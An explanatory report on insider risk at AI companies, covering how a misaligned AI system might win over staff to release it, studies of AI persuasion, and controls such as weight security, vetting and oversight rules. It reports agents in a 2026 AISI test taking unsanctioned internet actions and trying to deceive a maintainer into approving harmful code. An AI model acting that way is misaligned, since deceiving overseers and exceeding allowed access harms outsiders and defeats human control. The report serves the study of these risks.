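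Lemoine worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation and began talking to LaMDA in autumn 2021 to test it for hate speech. His concerns grew after the chatbot started producing text about its rights and personhood, according to BigDATAwire's *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (2022). *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that he transcribed nine conversations between LaMDA and Google researchers and submitted an argument that LaMDA was sentient. In one conversation, the chatbot called itself a person and said it feared being turned off. Lemoine said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, according to Bloomberg News' *Google Suspends Engineer Who Claimed AI Bot Had Become Sentient* (2022), so technical evidence was unlikely to change his mind.

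Google investigated Lemoine's claim, found it baseless and told him there was a lot of evidence against it. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that other AI researchers were nearly unanimous that Lemoine was wrong. Lemoine also took the matter outside the company, speaking to a member of the House Judiciary Committee about what he saw as Google's unethical treatment of LaMDA and bringing in a lawyer to represent the chatbot. Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules.

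Lemoine sympathized with LaMDA, and everything he did for it was an attempt to convince other people. His job was to test the chatbot for hate speech, which let him talk to it and gave him transcripts to publish. That work didn't require permission to copy LaMDA or lift its restrictions, so he lacked the access to do either. Google lost some confidential information but kept control of the system.

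He was also easy to deal with because he made his case openly, first to his employer and then to the press. A sympathiser who kept quiet and waited for a chance to act would have been much harder to find, and nobody knows whether Google had any.

It is hard to tell whether LaMDA recruited Lemoine or he volunteered, as most known American spies did. Lemoine denied having hired the lawyer. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) describes his account, in which LaMDA asked him to find a lawyer and he only made the introduction. But a chatbot writes in reply to its user, so his questions may have prompted the request as much as anything in the system did. If so, a system can gain a supporter without aiming to recruit anyone.

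People who test a model by talking to it for months, as he did, are among those most exposed to its influence, so employers have good reason not to give them the authority to release it.

### How many people become attached

The closest thing to a base rate for such cases comes from OpenAI. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, as do around 0.03% of messages. OpenAI counts attachment that seems to come at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer put the number of people showing these signs at 1.2 million.

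Among 1,000 staff, the same share would mean one or two attached people in any given week (1.5 on average), and a 78% chance of at least one. The total for a year depends on how long attachment lasts. If the same people stay attached all year, the total is still one or two. If attachment lasts a week and affects different people each time, nearly 80 of the 1,000 would become attached over the year.

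These numbers don't measure how often people break rules. Some of the people in OpenAI's count may not be attached, because the company accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. If its method wrongly flagged just 0.1% of unattached users, two-thirds of the people it flagged would be false alarms. Similarly, most people who fail a screening polygraph are loyal, because disloyal people are so rare that false alarms outnumber real cases.

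Being attached to a chatbot is also a long way from breaking a serious rule for it. Write q for the share of attached staff who would do so within a year if the system needed their help. The part of the per-person rate that comes from attachment is then:

p = 0.0015 × q

Nobody has measured q, so the table uses three possible values. It assumes that the same people stay attached all year and that all 1,000 staff have sufficient access.

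| Attached staff who would break the rule (q) | Per-person rate (p) | Chance of at least one among 1,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 150 in a million | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 15 in a million | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 in a million | 0.15% |

The lowest of these rates is close to the rate of known espionage among cleared Americans, and the highest is more than 100 times that. If only 12 of the 1,000 could lift the restriction, the chance would be 0.18% even at the highest value of q.

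ChatGPT's users may also be a poor guide to an AI company's staff. Some people turn to a chatbot for companionship, which few employees are likely to want from a programming agent at work. But staff may spend far more hours with AI than the average user. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. The heaviest users' conversations also had more emotional content, and some included discussions of AI consciousness. Lonely people may use chatbots more, though, so the study doesn't show that long hours with an AI system at work would make an engineer attached to it.

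Developers can influence the rate somewhat. OpenAI estimates that one update to ChatGPT cut responses that fell short of its standards on emotional reliance by about 80%. That figure describes ChatGPT's replies, not how its users feel. It also comes from a model whose training to discourage attachment seems to have worked, and such training may not work on a misaligned model.

### The maintainer who refused

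People can become attached to a system that isn't trying to win them over. In July 2026, AI agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did try to get what they needed from people who had no connection with the agents' work. AISI is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities.

UK AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times, using seven models. Its *Incident Report* identifies 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, with 19 actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

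Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. These percentages are rough guides at best, because the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the human maintainer of a real, publicly used software project into approving harmful code. The maintainer, who decides which changes go into the project, refused. Levy and colleagues note that a bystander had already called the change suspicious. That person helped stop the attack despite having no power to approve the code. An extra overseer who can raise an alarm but not release anything can help in the same way.

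The institute's investigation found no resulting real-world harm. But the institute says the margin was "narrow" in several cases, and that people's vigilance prevented success, since no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

For the test, the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. Neither company sells its model in that configuration. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that no permitted solution existed. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well. But these conditions don't fully explain the agents' behavior. No one had instructed them to deceive people, and some went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

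The unsanctioned activity lasted from July 25 to July 28. General security monitoring then detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute had no dedicated monitoring of this test as it ran. Such monitoring might have caught the activity sooner.

The incident provides much better evidence about the chance that an AI system approaches an overseer (a) than about the chance that the overseer then agrees (c). A model made the attempt without prompting, to complete a task that people had given it, so a system with no desire to escape could still approach an overseer. The incident provides only one refusal as evidence about c, and a single attempt would fail half the time even if half of all maintainers would have approved the code. The maintainer also had no working relationship with the agent, whereas an overseer may have relied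 on the same assistant every day for a year.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulated form to test whether the model could be excused because it thought the whole thing was a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, although the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Levy and colleagues add that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra showed a similar propensity to deceive in a new test that the institute built after the incident.

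These results matter to an organisation that monitors its models by reading their reasoning. A reviewer who reads that the target is only part of a test may take the attempt for a harmless misunderstanding. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats the case as serious even though it caused no harm.

### AI systems against human persuaders

Controlled trials are better than single cases for studying c because they count everyone who was approached, including the people who said no. In recent trials, researchers have also paid human persuaders to do their best, so the AI systems faced real competition.

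Liu, Salvi and colleagues recruited 1,242 people for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Some took a ten-question quiz that rewarded correct answers. Most quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might give unhelpful advice.

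Quiz takers gave the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%. Many of those quiz takers would have been wrong anyway, so the drop in accuracy is a better measure of the damage. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right, compared with 62% for those misled by a human and 55% for those misled by Claude. Among people who had been warned, Claude therefore lowered accuracy about twice as much as paid humans did.

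Claude's advantage shrank during the quiz, from about 13 percentage points on the first question to roughly four on the last. After people confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human persuaders saw no such drop. An AI system that misleads its overseers could similarly lose their trust, but only if they find out that it was wrong. That may be hard, because many decisions about AI systems don't have clear answers as quiz questions do.

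A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not significantly outperform humans overall, but it did when arguing for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2% on comparable questions).

The largest trial used stronger models and more skilled opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much more the AI systems moved it.

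| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which issues to argue and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand. When 43 of them returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind it.

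The AI systems had an advantage over the coached debaters because the AI wrote about five times as many words per message and replied almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared. An employer could set similar limits on the messages an AI system sends to the people who approve its requests. These limits would reduce the system's influence but not eliminate it, because the restricted AI still moved opinion about 70% as far as the unrestricted one. They would also make the system less useful for explaining complicated work.

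Overseers may not notice when a system misleads them. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive.

When the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so for staff who talk to the same system every day, and the researchers say the effect of repeated conversations still needs testing. An effect that lasts only an afternoon could also be enough to persuade someone to release an AI system, because releasing it takes only minutes.

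### From an opinion to a broken rule

People can change their opinions without giving anything up, so researchers have also tested whether AI can change what people do. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

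In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to support real campaigns. A conversation with an AI system made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition in the first of two experiments and 19.7 points more likely in the second. To sign, they had to give their names and email addresses on a separate website.

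The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the two effects were essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). A model's success at changing minds is therefore a poor predictor of its success at getting people to act, let alone break a rule.

The AI conversation also had little effect when the action took effort. Participants in the first experiment could raise more money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. The conversation added an average of 2.3 clicks, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. Clicking is tedious but safe, whereas an employee who breaks a security rule risks dismissal or prosecution and usually knows it.

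Employees have other protections that a survey participant lacks. They have learned the rule in advance, so they don't have to decide mid-conversation whether a request is acceptable. They can ask a colleague or take a day to think. A good organisation will also have told them to be suspicious of anyone, human or machine, who asks for an exception.

Most of these protections work only if the employee recognises that a rule is at stake. An overseer who has been persuaded knowingly breaks the rule, but one who has been deceived thinks the request complies with it. The code maintainer in July only had to believe something false, not give up a principle. The quiz is therefore a closer comparison for deception than the petitions are. Its participants were often misled even though they had money to lose, but the sums were small and the participants were not trained reviewers.

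In the petition experiments, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, whereas the increase in action came mainly from people who already did. An AI system looking for help would similarly need to do less to get it from an employee who already sympathised with it, as Lemoine did with LaMDA. The one or two in 1,000 staff who are attached to the system could therefore account for much of the risk, even if most such people would never break a rule.

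A modest average effect can also matter a great deal in a large workforce. Suppose that people's willingness to break a certain rule follows a bell curve, and that only 1 in 10,000 is willing enough to break it. If an AI system moved everybody half a standard deviation in that direction, about 6 in 10,000 would be willing. Almost nobody would behave differently, but among 1,000 people with sufficient access, the chance that at least one would be willing to break the rule would rise from 9.5% to 47%. These numbers are only an illustration, because willingness to break rules may not follow a bell curve and the most loyal employees may not move at all.

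Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers how much a misaligned system's persuasion would raise the chance that an engineer approves flawed code. Their estimates ranged from under 5 percentage points to over 30.

Experiments could narrow that range, but it would be hard to show that c is low enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 employees would comply, researchers would have to test about 300 and see all of them refuse. For 1 in 1,000, they would have to see about 3,000 refuse with no exceptions, and many AI companies couldn't test that many people.

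## How AI companies guard against their own staff

AI companies can't easily test how many of their employees would comply, so they have to guard against staff whose reliability they don't know. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in a San Francisco conference room that executives used. Federal agents arrested one of the company's engineers on October 9. Although this case involves alleged spying on people, it is relevant because the same controls have to work against an employee who spies for a government and one who helps an AI system.

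### The recording device at OpenAI

The complaint summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that the engineer hid the recorder in the room. OpenAI determined that the recorder had been there since about September 28, concealed in toilet paper, and that its contents were encrypted. The engineer had worked at the company since July 2025 and was not authorised to enter the room or attend meetings there. Security cameras recorded him near the room on several dates. Meetings there often covered confidential research, product plans and dealings with governments.

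Prosecutors have not said why he might have wanted the recordings. They say he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). A court filing also alleges that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

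Prosecutors argued that he had been days away from fleeing to Saudi Arabia. His lawyers answered that the trip was for a paternity leave of about two months, that he had always planned to return, and that he had bought his family's tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation.

The former OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that he stole its code or customers' data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. The trial is due to begin on January 20, 2027.

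On November 24 a judge granted bail to the Saudi former OpenAI engineer, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that he must pay $500,000 of the $1 million bond and that three long-term friends guarantee the rest. On November 25, prosecutors asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports that they were to make their case at a hearing on December 3.

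If the allegations are true, the person who bugged the room would not have been on a list of people authorised to use it. A company that wants to know how many people could do a particular harm has to count everyone who could gain access, with or without permission.

One alleged case doesn't give a reliable rate. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees, one spy in a year would be a rate of 1 in 5,000, about 200 times the rate of known espionage among cleared Americans. But OpenAI attracts attention because its staff found a device. A fair estimate would also have to include companies where nobody found one, some of which may have undetected devices.

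### What former employees said about earlier lapses

Several former employees were not surprised by the discovery. AsiaOne reports that, according to five people familiar with the matter, staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 and had taken them to senior leaders and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

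One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some thieves, but they no longer offer much protection because AI agents can search that much material quickly. Staff also worried about research documents on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and GitHub, where programmers share code.

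OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its main repository does not contain the numerical values that determine how its models behave. A spokesperson said the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and governments, and that its recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". One of the sources said that in August, before anyone found the recorder, the executive now in charge of securing internal systems reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work.

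The sources are anonymous, and people who have left a company may judge it harshly. But the two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI could have protected its models well while letting too many people read about how it built them. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. That pressure would affect every AI company at once, much as staff shortages push many military commanders towards leniency.

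### Who can copy a model

The controls that AI companies publish focus on model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions, and the developer can't take the copy back.

Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* says that access to the model's weights requires authorisation from two people. The company also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them over the network in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second. At a megabyte per second, copying them would take nearly 12 days, which gives the security team far longer to notice. The limit would not stop someone who could remove the storage drives.

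The two-party rule could fail as such rules have failed elsewhere, for instance if the second person approves requests without understanding them. Anthropic also does not promise that its security will stop every insider. Shortly before it activated ASL-3, it revised its policy to exclude insiders working for a state and what it called sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The two-party rule still applies to these people.

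This leaves out the employees who matter most. Someone in the sales department may have no way to reach the weights, so a promise to stop that person achieves little. Anthropic excluded most of the people who have enough access, or nearly enough. The exclusion is honest, however, and more informative than a promise to stop everyone. Anthropic published a new version of the policy in February 2026.

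OpenAI described a similar control in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which says that several people must approve any grant of access to the storage that holds its research model weights. OpenAI's framework for managing severe risks says safeguards must be robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external", as *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes. That wording covers all insiders but doesn't specify how skilled or well funded an insider the safeguards must stop, so an outsider would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had broken the promise.

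### RAND's security levels

Google DeepMind ties its commitments to a scale that RAND published in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). The scale defines five security levels, each by the strongest attackers a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the security should probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
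| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Insiders first appear at level 3. A spy service can also recruit or plant an employee, and a company would need level 4 or 5 to resist that. So the same employee could be a level 3 threat alone and a level 5 threat with a government's help.

DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give significant help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommends level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and level 4 for those that could automate it. By RAND's definitions, the security recommended for a model that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction doesn't have to stop an insider. DeepMind's actual protections may be stronger than the framework recommends.

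The scale has no level for an insider with help from a capable AI system. An ordinary employee might not know how to defeat a company's monitoring, but could learn how from a misaligned model. A company with level 3 security might then face someone with authorized access and the skills of a level 4 attacker.

### Hiring people to watch the staff

AI companies have begun to draw on intelligence agencies' experience with spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, hired in August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic says it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider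 risk. These accounts show that the companies now take insider threats more seriously, but they give no figures for staff or detected cases, so it is unclear how much safer the companies are.

Some of the changes are physical. OpenAI has added turnstiles and "tented spaces" and separated private meeting rooms from public ones. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These measures reduce the number of people who could plant a recorder, without requiring anyone to judge a colleague's character.

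Anthropic warns in its filing with the US financial regulator that people have tried to get jobs at the company under false identities. Screening is much better suited to finding these applicants than to finding future traitors, because an employer can verify an identity. If 1 applicant in 1,000 is an impostor, and a check catches 90% of impostors and wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine applicants, about 47% of the people it flags will be impostors. In the National Research Council's polygraph example, 0.5% of the people who failed were spies. A genuine applicant who was flagged could also clear up the mistake by producing better documents.

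The filing also warns that governments and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join. An identity check can't detect that, which is one reason to employ people to monitor staff continuously. But a team that reads everyone's logs has unusually broad access and knows which behaviour triggers an alarm. Guards committed a large share of the thefts in RAND's database of insider crime, so a company should apply the same controls to this team as to other staff. Someone outside the team should check how it handles alerts about its own members.

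### Proposals for vetting AI staff

An American company can't get security clearances for its engineers just by requesting them. The government grants clearances to people who need access to government secrets, and most of what an AI company wants to protect belongs to the company. Some experts therefore want a vetting system designed for AI.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society about what would most improve AI security. One of its priorities is personnel vetting "adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities". This is grouped with other measures that need cooperation between companies and governments, because a company may lack the information or money to respond to a foreign intelligence service on its own. The group also includes proposals for the government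 to share classified intelligence about threats and to fund security measures that companies can't justify commercially.

The experts' top priority was a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. Vetting did not make the top ten, but two technical proposals that would also reduce the danger from insiders did. One is to process weights inside specialised hardware that keeps them secret even while a model is running, and the other is to store them in a tamper-resistant device. If either worked well, an administrator who maintained the computers would not automatically be able to copy the model.

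That order of priorities makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft. If hardware let only ten administrators copy a model instead of 200, the risk would fall about twentyfold. To match that, vetting would have to make each of the 200 about 20 times less likely to steal it. But hardware can't protect a model from the people whose job is to decide when to release it, so they would still need vetting.

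Several of the paper's authors work for or own part of Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose that some of the recommendations, including those on testing and auditing, could expand Irregular's market. They don't list personnel vetting among its services, so this conflict of interest gives less reason to doubt the vetting proposal than the higher-ranked proposal for security audits.

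A clearance-like system would also need continuing checks and people to investigate the results. The US government's automated checks produce about 4.5 alerts a year for every 100 people. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would get about 225 alerts a year if it enrolled them all, almost all about harmless people. If it enrolled only the 100 with sufficient access, it would get four or five. Investigators could examine those properly, and the other 4,900 employees would keep their privacy.

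### Telling regulators how many people have access

Outsiders know little about how well any of these controls work. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide published in April 2026, proposes regular reports on the models that companies use internally, often before releasing them to the public. These models can be more dangerous than public ones, because they are usually more capable and some lack the filters that block harmful requests.

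The guide treats human insiders and AI systems that misbehave on their own as separate dangers. For insiders, it asks companies to report on means, motive and opportunity. Means is how much harm a model could help someone do. Motive covers vetting procedures and records of security violations. Opportunity covers monitoring, defences against deception and the number of people at each level of access.

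The number of people who can copy a model is the most useful figure for estimating the chance that one person releases a system. Without it, a regulator can't distinguish a company where 12 people have that access from one where 1,200 do. The regulator should also ask how many people can lift a restriction alone, since more than one level of access might be enough to do it.

The guide recommends that companies send their insider reports to regulators confidentially, because describing the defences publicly would help a malicious employee. This is sensible, but it means independent researchers can't check the reports. A company could safely publish some of the information, such as whether one person can ever copy a model alone.

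Laws in California and New York require large developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use of their models and to follow their own plans, but the laws set no minimum standard for those plans. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies that sign it commit to protect against insider threats, including theft or sabotage by the models themselves.

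The guide notes that leading developers admit they cannot yet stop the most sophisticated insiders. It covers insiders who work with foreign governments or criminals, but its two categories leave a gap, because an employee who helps a misaligned model belongs in both, and a company could describe each danger thoroughly without mentioning that they might combine.

Safety cases can have the same weakness. Outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case found that it did not sufficiently support its reliance on human oversight. A company that counts human review as a safeguard should have to give evidence of how often its own reviewers miss a dangerous request or approve one they should refuse. It could get some of that evidence by planting test requests that reviewers can't recognise as tests.

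### Auditors before standards

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The US government set these deadlines to implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI.

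The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. At first, auditors may have to judge each company mainly against its own promises, which vary widely between companies. For example, an auditor could confirm that Anthropic met its ASL-3 standard without examining the insiders whom that standard excluded.

Good auditors can still find problems that don't show up in written policies. The US Defense Department's auditors discovered unlocked server racks at the National Security Agency only because they visited the rooms. AI auditors could try to open the conference room door with an ordinary employee's badge, or have an unauthorized person request a copy of a model. Auditors have less power to insist on such tests when a company's commitments are voluntary, and a company that chooses and pays its auditor may prefer one who doesn't insist on them.

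### Privacy and nationality

Vetting burdens even employees who would never harm anyone. A check modelled on government clearances may cover their debts, relationships, foreign relatives and medical history. Soldiers who guard nuclear weapons accept that kind of scrutiny as part of an unusual job, but a programmer at an AI company may take a job elsewhere. A programmer who is depressed may also avoid treatment for fear of losing access. A company can reduce that fear by letting only a doctor see medical details and advise it on whether the person can do the work.

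DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) report in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* that researchers concluded from the accusation at OpenAI that AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Nationality checks are a different response, and they are easy and tempting, particularly after such an accusation.

An example shows why that is the better lesson. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees who are citizens, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of spying in a given year, and 1,000 foreign nationals who are each ten times as likely to spy, perhaps because their governments can threaten relatives at home. Dismissing every foreign national would remove 71% of the expected spies. But the company would lose a fifth of its staff to prevent about one case every ten years, and nearly everyone it dismissed would have been loyal.

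If the company instead limited sensitive access to 100 people, with the same mix of nationalities as before, it would cut the expected number of spies with that access by 98% without dismissing anyone. Attackers might concentrate on those 100 people, which would reduce the benefit. But they could also respond to a ban on foreigners by recruiting citizens, and all 209 spies in Herbig's database were Americans.

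US law generally forbids employers to discriminate by national origin, with some exceptions for national security. A citizenship rule might not have applied to the accused engineer for much longer. He has lived in the United States for 15 years, and his lawyers said in October that he was due to have a citizenship interview in November, ABC News reports.

### Spies and whistleblowers

Strict controls can also discourage employees from revealing a danger that their employer would prefer to keep quiet. A whistleblower and a spy may both copy confidential documents and show them to outsiders. Monitoring software can record the copying but not whether the public had a good reason to see the documents, and the documents may embarrass the employer that judges the case.

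OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers is a disputed example. The company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers in Dispute Over AI Risks* (2026). *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the mishandling of information as alleged and says the dismissals raise questions about AI oversight and independent testing.

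The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule and also had a serious safety concern. Whether the dismissals were justified depends on what they shared, who received it and whether they had a safe way to raise the concern first. Companies need to be able to dismiss people who give away secrets, since an unenforced rule won't deter a spy.

But colleagues who see a dismissal as punishment for criticism may stop reporting other things, including an AI system's attempt to win them over. If half of the people it approaches would report the attempt and 1 in 1,000 would comply, the chance that someone complies before anyone reports is at most 0.2%. If fear lowers the share who would report to 1 in 20, that chance rises to about 2%. This tenfold increase could cancel out the benefit of vetting that made every employee several times more reliable. Fear can also affect the whole staff at once, because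 everyone hears about the same dismissal.

California's law bars large AI developers from punishing employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if those employees report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. These developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The law doesn't give the same protection to employees who go to a journalist, so those who distrust both managers and officials remain exposed to retaliation.

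A company can lower that risk by having someone other than the criticised managers investigate leaks, and by letting staff take concerns to an outsider who is allowed to see confidential material. The new auditors could do this job. They would need authority to read the documents and report directly to the board, and the company would have to promise in writing not to punish employees for talking to them.

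## The EU AI Act's human overseers and its two-person check

American companies accepted the White House accord voluntarily, but the European Union's AI Act legally requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. A programming agent isn't high-risk merely because it can run commands, so the Act's rules don't cover most of the people who oversee AI inside AI companies. The rules still show what legislators think an overseer needs, and in one case they require a check by two people.

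### What the law asks of overseers

The Act divides responsibility between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
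- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much, which is called automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely, with a button or something similar

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to appoint overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, but otherwise leaves the deployer free to organise the work. The article sets no minimum number of overseers and no limit on how many people can override the system.

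Neither article requires a deployer to check an overseer's background, watch for later signs of trouble or remove someone who becomes unreliable. A well-trained overseer who takes bribes could therefore meet every requirement in both articles. Other laws may still require some deployers, such as police forces or banks, to vet their staff.

### Later dates, and systems that may escape

None of these duties applied in December 2026. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the date is now August 2, 2028. The legislators postponed the duties partly because of delays in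 writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. They did weaken a more general duty to teach staff about AI. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's learning, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

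The oversight rules apply to systems already in use when the rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. But a private security company that installed face recognition in November 2027 and never significantly changed it might never have to follow the two-person check.

### Two people for one match

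Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance, usually by comparing their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Either person can therefore block action by refusing to confirm the match.

The clause is meant to protect people from the consequences of an incorrect match. It is much looser than the Air Force's rule for nuclear weapons, which requires two people who have passed the military's reliability screening and can each see what the other does. "Separately" is the only word in Article 14(5) that suggests independence. The clause doesn't require the second person to come from another unit or to be unaware of the first person's answer.

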